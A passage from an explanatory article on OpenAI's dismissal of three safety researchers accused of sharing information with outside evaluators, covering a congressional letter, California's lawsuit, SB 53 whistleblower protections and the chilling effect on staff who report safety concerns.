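Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. All three writers support AI whistleblowers and openly criticize OpenAI. The timing is awkward for the company, but it is weak evidence of a motive because the leak investigation had begun before the accord.

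### After the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the case. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer.

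OpenAI has kept its ties with outside evaluators, though the researchers had feared it would cut them. Later in October it said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, blaming a culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. The suit is about the attack rather than the dismissals, but SB 53 lets safety staff report to the attorney general, among other officials, so OpenAI's employees now know that someone they can report to is interested in the company's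 safety culture.

SB 53 may do little for the three researchers. It protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. The concerns the researchers raised with colleagues might qualify if they described a specific catastrophic danger, but OpenAI would argue that it dismissed the researchers for another reason.

### How a disputed dismissal affects the next report

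Their former colleagues have to decide what to do without knowing who is right. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI has $5 million of unvested equity and wants to tell METR about a weak safeguard. Before October she thought there was a 1% chance that she would lose her job for doing so, an expected loss of $50,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 4%, the expected loss becomes $200,000, even though nobody has threatened her.

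The safest thing for her is to say less to METR, whether or not she believes OpenAI retaliated. If it did, people who criticise the company are in danger. If the researchers did break the rules, then experienced people whose work involved outside evaluators misjudged or ignored the limits, and she might misjudge them too. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey or a count of reports from before and after the dismissals. Some staff may also react by going straight to a regulator or a journalist.

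A company can reduce this fear even if it was right to dismiss someone. It can give the person written reasons and let an independent reviewer see the evidence and say publicly whether it supports those reasons. It can also tell staff exactly what they may share. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to its own employees' and told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, including the designs of its models.

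A rule like that makes it much easier for an engineer to know when she is safe. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang were worried about the designs of the models, and Anthropic's rule would not have let them discuss those designs with METR either. Staff who are worried about a secret design need someone else to tell, such as a board member or a government official who is cleared to see the design and does not report to the executives who approved it.
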